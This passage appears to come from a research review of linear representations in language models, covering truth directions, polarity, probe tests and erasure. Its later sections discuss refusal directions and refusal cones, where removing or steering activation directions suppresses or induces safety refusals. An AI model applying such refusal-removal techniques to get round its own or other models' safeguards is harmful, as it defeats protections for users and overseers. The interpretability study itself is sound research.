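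Better matching can even make a concept look less one-dimensional. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and recorded the activation at the full stop, which both sentences share. A classifier trained on the full activations beat the leading direction by an average of 0.094 in AUC. When Vicidomini left out the full stop, so that the last token was the answer word itself, the gap shrank to 0.016. He attributes the apparent one-dimensionality in the second case to the answer words, but this is doubtful, because before the first layer the words alone separated true from false with an AUC of only 0.534. If the gap is a sign of further dimensions, as Vicidomini believes, there are more of them in the better-matched recording, taken at the full stop.

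Of the three premises, then, only the one about definition bears directly on the conclusion.

### Truth and polarity

A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Classifiers that learn to separate true from false affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They label a statement $\tau=+1$ if it is true and $-1$ if it is false, and $p=+1$ if it is affirmative and $-1$ if it is negated. Their model of its activation is

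$$h = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average activation for the statement's dataset. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true whatever the polarity. The direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and negation reverses it. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$, which is why it can fail on negated ones. At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ alone separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUC of 0.98.

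Bürger and colleagues put affirmative and negated statements in separate datasets, each with its own $\mu$, so the model has no term for polarity itself. Comparing statements across polarities requires one, $p\,q$, where $q$ is the direct effect of polarity. Four statements about Paris show what each term represents.

| Statement | Truth $\tau$ | Polarity $p$ | Product $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
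| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product is $+1$ whenever the sentence names the right country, with or without "not", so it is the truth value of the proposition before negation.

Schouten and Bloem's replication supports this reading. They compared these four versions of statements about many cities in Llama 2 7B and found three directions: the truth of the statement, the truth of the unnegated proposition, and polarity. Held-out statements separate clearly along each direction, which is evidence that the model represents all three. The number of directions and the right angles between them are weaker evidence, because the averages of four versions can give at most three directions and the method always makes them perpendicular.

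There are two ways to pair true statements with false ones in this table. Both give two directions, but the second direction is different.

| What both members of a pair share | Difference vectors, true minus false | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | $2(t_G+t_P)$ and $2(t_G-t_P)$ | $t_G$ and $t_P$ |
| Country | $2(t_G+q)$ and $2(t_G-q)$ | $t_G$ and $q$ |

Both designs use the same statements, so the average difference is $2t_G$ in both. When the statements in each pair share a country, "not" appears in the false statement of one pair and the true statement of the other. Its effect $q$ is a nuisance difference that varies between pairs, and few people would count it as part of truth.

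The direction $t_P$ is harder to classify, and there is a reasonable case for each label:

- It is an interaction, because both members of a pair have the same polarity and the effect of truth changes with that polarity.
- It is a nuisance, because the members name different countries, and the right country appears in the true member of affirmative pairs but in the false member of negated pairs.
- It is a facet, because anyone who knows a statement's polarity can use $t_P$ to tell whether the statement is true.

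The difference vectors fit all three descriptions equally well, since $\tau p$ is both a product of two features and a feature in its own right. Whether $t_P$ belongs to the concept therefore depends on how the concept is defined. If truth means the truth of the whole statement, $t_P$ is not a facet of it, because in a balanced set the value of $\tau p$ alone gives no information about $\tau$. If the concept is the model's knowledge of where cities are, $t_P$ is the main direction and $t_G$ is the extra one.

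The order in which the directions appear across layers also suggests that $t_P$ is an intermediate result. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 0.38 and $t_G$ about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues chose for Llama 3 8B, each explained about 0.33. By the middle of the network, $t_G$ dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth.

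Classifiers trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. Poulis and colleagues say these classifiers mainly capture polarity. But the classifiers also separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, which polarity alone can't do. Detecting whether the city and country in a statement match, regardless of negation, would produce both results. The model may first look up the fact and then apply the negation, in which case the two dimensions counted at layer 12 reflect two steps of one calculation.

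Vicidomini ran an SVD on pairs of both polarities in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The leading direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$, so keeping only that direction would lose most of the general truth direction. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of $-0.415$. If they are equally long, $t_P$ accounts for 71 per cent of each one's squared length and $t_G$ for 29 per cent.

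Holding polarity fixed makes the second direction disappear, as expected if that direction is a nuisance. With affirmative pairs only, adding a second direction did not improve classification (AUC 0.931, against 0.938 for one direction). However, the remaining direction is $t_G+t_P$, which works poorly on negated statements. In Vicidomini's tests, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where $t_G$ had an AUC of 0.954.

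### Three tests

Given a definition, three tests help to decide whether a direction fits it.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The direction predicts the concept label while the nuisance stays fixed | It carries information about the concept that the nuisance can't supply | That the model uses this information |
| It still predicts the label on unseen topics and templates | It is not specific to the prompts that produced it | That it isn't a nuisance common to all the prompts |
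| Changing the activation along it changes the behaviour | It can affect the behaviour | That it represents the concept |

For the prediction test, the researcher groups texts by length, topic or polarity and checks whether the direction separates the labels within each group, with the same sign in every group. Bürger and colleagues found that $t_P$ had an AUC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. If a classifier were refitted in each group, this reversal would be hidden and $t_P$ would pass the test.

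Naowarat and colleagues' measures extend the test to whole subspaces. Retention is how accurately a classifier can read the concept from inside the subspace, and leakage is how accurately it can read the concept from outside. Purity is how poorly a classifier can read a second concept from inside the subspace, and interference is how much removing the subspace damages that second concept. If the second concept is a nuisance such as length, low purity would suggest that the subspace also represents length. But more than one subspace can have good retention, as the two gender subspaces in BERT showed.

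The transfer test excludes directions that depend on one topic or one set of phrases. Bürger and colleagues fitted $t_G$ and $t_P$ while leaving out one topic at a time, with topics ranging from animal classes to chemical symbols. On the omitted topics, $t_G$ separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated. $t_P$ also transferred, and its sign again reversed between affirmative and negated statements. So $t_P$ doesn't depend on a single topic, but transfer alone isn't enough to make it part of the concept of truth.

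Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions from the two templates were almost perpendicular in early and middle layers, whereas differently worded instructions gave similar directions. The results were consistent in the layers where truth becomes readable when both templates ended with the same punctuation, so the last token doesn't explain the difference. The model may represent truth differently when it has to judge a statement than when it only reads one. If so, a direction that fails to transfer may still represent truth under one kind of instruction.

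Their counting tasks raise the same problem. A classifier trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of 0.57 on statements about five cities, while one trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The information was therefore present in the five-city task, but along another direction. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model solves the two-city version by simple comparison rather than counting. Since both directions predict correctness, a researcher studying correctness in general might call them facets of the concept, while one studying factual recall might exclude the counting direction.

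### What interventions add

A classifier can read information that the model never uses. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests for this by removing directions from a layer until no linear classifier can read a label there, then measuring how much the model's task performance drops. On Parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even, erasing the label in one model took 23 directions. A newly trained classifier then scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the model performed as well as before. A layer can therefore carry a label in many more directions than the model needs. In two other models, with 130 and 160 million parameters, the same erasure removed most of the performance on this task.

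As with nuisance projection, an erasure should be compared with erasing a random subspace of the same size. For Dyck, a task about matching brackets, the erasure covered 256 directions, a third of the layer. Erasing 256 random directions reduced one model's above-chance performance by 42 per cent, so a large drop on Dyck is weak evidence that the erased directions are specific to bracket matching.

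*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports convincing evidence that one concept, the number of characters in a line of text, occupies several directions. The model tracks this count to break lines in the right place. The directions were found by averaging the activations for each character count and taking the principal components of these averages. Removing the leading components had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Changing the count within a six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where the model broke the line.

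A character count is a single number, so the six directions are not six facets of it. If the averages for successive counts follow a curve, the curve can span several directions even though one number determines each point on it. Explaining the six directions does not require a difference in length or topic. The experiment shows that six directions are sufficient, but not that all six are necessary.

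An intervention can also work for the wrong reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, removing language directions could raise accuracy on mathematics problems by moving the model's answers into English or Chinese. The edit with the highest accuracy did worse when answers also had to be in the language of the problem. The language directions affected accuracy, but accuracy didn't measure what the edit was supposed to improve.

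Removing a direction can also have a strong effect opposite to the expected one. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction at one layer of OLMo-3 while the model answered 100 harmful requests. This changed 33 answers from compliance to refusal and 17 the other way, raising the refusal rate from 0.62 to 0.78. Removing each of five random directions changed no answers, so the refusal direction clearly matters to the decision, even though removing it didn't suppress refusal in this test.

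### Steering dimensionality and two kinds of refusal

Steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions with which an intervention can reliably induce and suppress a behaviour. In their study of refusal, Wang and colleagues call a behaviour steerable with $t$ directions only if control improves as the number of directions rises to $t$ and further directions add little. Both patterns must hold whether the intervention adds the directions or removes them. An intervention succeeds only if the reply is both changed and coherent.

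The experiments covered one, two, three and five directions in two models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 queries in each setting and three replies per query. For refusal of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, and more added little. For refusal in general contexts, where an instruction tells the model to decline even harmless requests, five directions were not enough.

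These results are not what we would expect if steering dimensionality followed the apparent rank. The pairs for harmful requests were unmatched, so they should have put many topic directions into the difference matrix, whereas the pairs for general refusal at least shared a query. The unmatched set should therefore have needed more directions for steering. A variance-based count includes nuisance directions because they enlarge the spectrum, but an intervention test can exclude those that don't help control the behaviour.

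The failure with five directions is weaker evidence than the success with one. If one direction works, one is sufficient, but a set of five can fail because they are the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues took the general-refusal directions from the last token of finished answers, after the model had already refused or complied, so those activations may represent what a refusal sounds like more than the decision to refuse. A smaller subspace from another token might still control the behaviour.

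The way the interventions failed also gives little reason to think that a sixth or seventh direction would have completed the set. In Llama, adding directions from one construction method reached nearly its full effect with three directions, but removing them remained ineffective in all four test settings. In Qwen, removing directions changed refusals but also made the replies less coherent.

The directions for harmful requests hardly affected general refusal, so the model seems to produce the two kinds of refusal differently, even though the replies may use the same words. Both kinds are facets of one concept if refusal means any reply that declines, but general refusal is a separate behaviour if refusal means a response to harm.

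### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, reach a very different number for refusal of harmful requests. They did not count directions in a difference spectrum. They used optimisation to search for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ such that every combination

$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

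controls refusal, apart from $r=0$. Such a set of combinations is a cone. The coefficients can't be negative because the opposite of a direction that increases refusal would reduce it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Unmatched prompts can't have inflated this number in the way they inflate a spectrum, since the search used the effect on the model's output.

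The least effective directions in a cone became much worse as its dimension rose, though more slowly in larger models. The limit of "up to five" therefore depends on a judgment about how much decline to accept, just as choosing a variance threshold requires a judgment about how much variance to keep.

Wang and colleagues' steering dimensionality of one is compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' five-dimensional cone because the two numbers measure different things. Steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions that suffices for steering. The dimension of a cone is the largest number of perpendicular directions for which every non-negative combination still works. Even a model with a single refusal signal can have a minimum of one and a much larger maximum.

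Suppose a behaviour depends only on $w^\top h$, where $w$ is a unit vector, and appears when this value is high enough. We can choose $N$ perpendicular unit vectors that each have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt N$ with $w$. Every non-zero combination of them with non-negative coefficients has a positive component along $w$, so adding it to $h$ pushes towards the behaviour. These combinations form an $N$-dimensional cone, although the model uses only one direction.

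| Dimension of the cone | Effect of adding one edge vector, relative to $w$ | Share of a signal along $w$ that removing one edge vector deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 20% |

In this example, directions near the edges of the cone work worst, and they get worse as the cone gains dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues observed the same pattern. So a five-dimensional cone is not enough to show that refusal has five separate mechanisms, though the pattern doesn't prove that refusal has only one signal.

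Wollschläger and colleagues looked for stronger evidence with a criterion called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one does not change how strongly the activations align with the other in any examined layer. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because removing one can still change the activations' alignment with the other in later layers. They found several refusal directions independent of each other and of the difference of means. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which they interpret as evidence for distinct mechanisms.

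The example with one signal can also explain part of this. Removing all $N$ edge vectors deletes the whole signal, so their effects add up even though there is only one mechanism. If $w$ were exactly the difference of means, a direction perpendicular to it would have no effect. The independent directions did have an effect, so that version of the example is wrong. But a constant nuisance difference between harmful and harmless prompts could have tilted the difference of means away from $w$, leaving part of the signal outside it. Several mechanisms are also possible. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised every direction on the same target answers, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

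Directions that represent different facets of refusal should affect different requests, or affect them in different ways, while interchangeable routes to one behaviour should mostly affect the same requests. In Gemma 2 2B, choosing the best of a few directions for each request changed more answers than sampling the same number of replies with one direction, though the advantage faded as the number of samples grew. This suggests that the directions differ somewhat in which requests they affect, as dissimilar template vectors did for other behaviours, but it doesn't link any direction to a recognisable part of refusal. For harmful requests, interchangeable routes currently seem the better explanation, because a single direction is enough to induce or suppress refusal and no one has identified what the others would represent.

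### High variance and little effect

Wollschläger and colleagues chose directions for their effect, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's nested rank sweep adds directions in order of variance and measures the effect of each larger set. The directions are the leading eigenvectors of the paired differences between moral and neutral texts. For two matched requests that call for opposite judgments, the experiment replaces one request's activation with the other's, but only within the first $k$ directions. It then measures how far the activation at the point of decision moves along the refusal direction, as a share of the movement after a full replacement. It measures moral judgment separately in the same way.

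The refusal results come from OLMo-3 and 42 matched pairs, of which 23 belong to the original run and 19 to a replication.

| Directions included | Refusal, with 95% interval | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

The direction with the highest variance captures 97 per cent of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, but it transfers almost none of the effect on refusal or on judgment. A single direction for harm transfers 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that a direction's variance does not measure its causal relevance.

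The result supports this warning, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores the leading direction. The replacement can transfer only what differs between the two requests. Both may resemble moral texts more than neutral ones, for instance because both concern someone's conduct. If their values along the leading direction are nearly the same, exchanging those values changes little, even if the model relies on that direction. The leading direction would then represent whether a text has moral content, while the requests differ in whether the conduct is good or bad.

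Evidence that judgment uses more dimensions than refusal is limited, even though the refusal figures in the table stop rising after three directions. A related comparison of the two gave a difference of 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 matched pairs would be needed to resolve it. About three quarters of the effect on refusal comes from outside the 16 directions, so the levelling-off describes only how refusal responds within this moral subspace. A similar test in Llama 3.1 8B gave a transfer of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, with no sign of the gap seen in OLMo-3.
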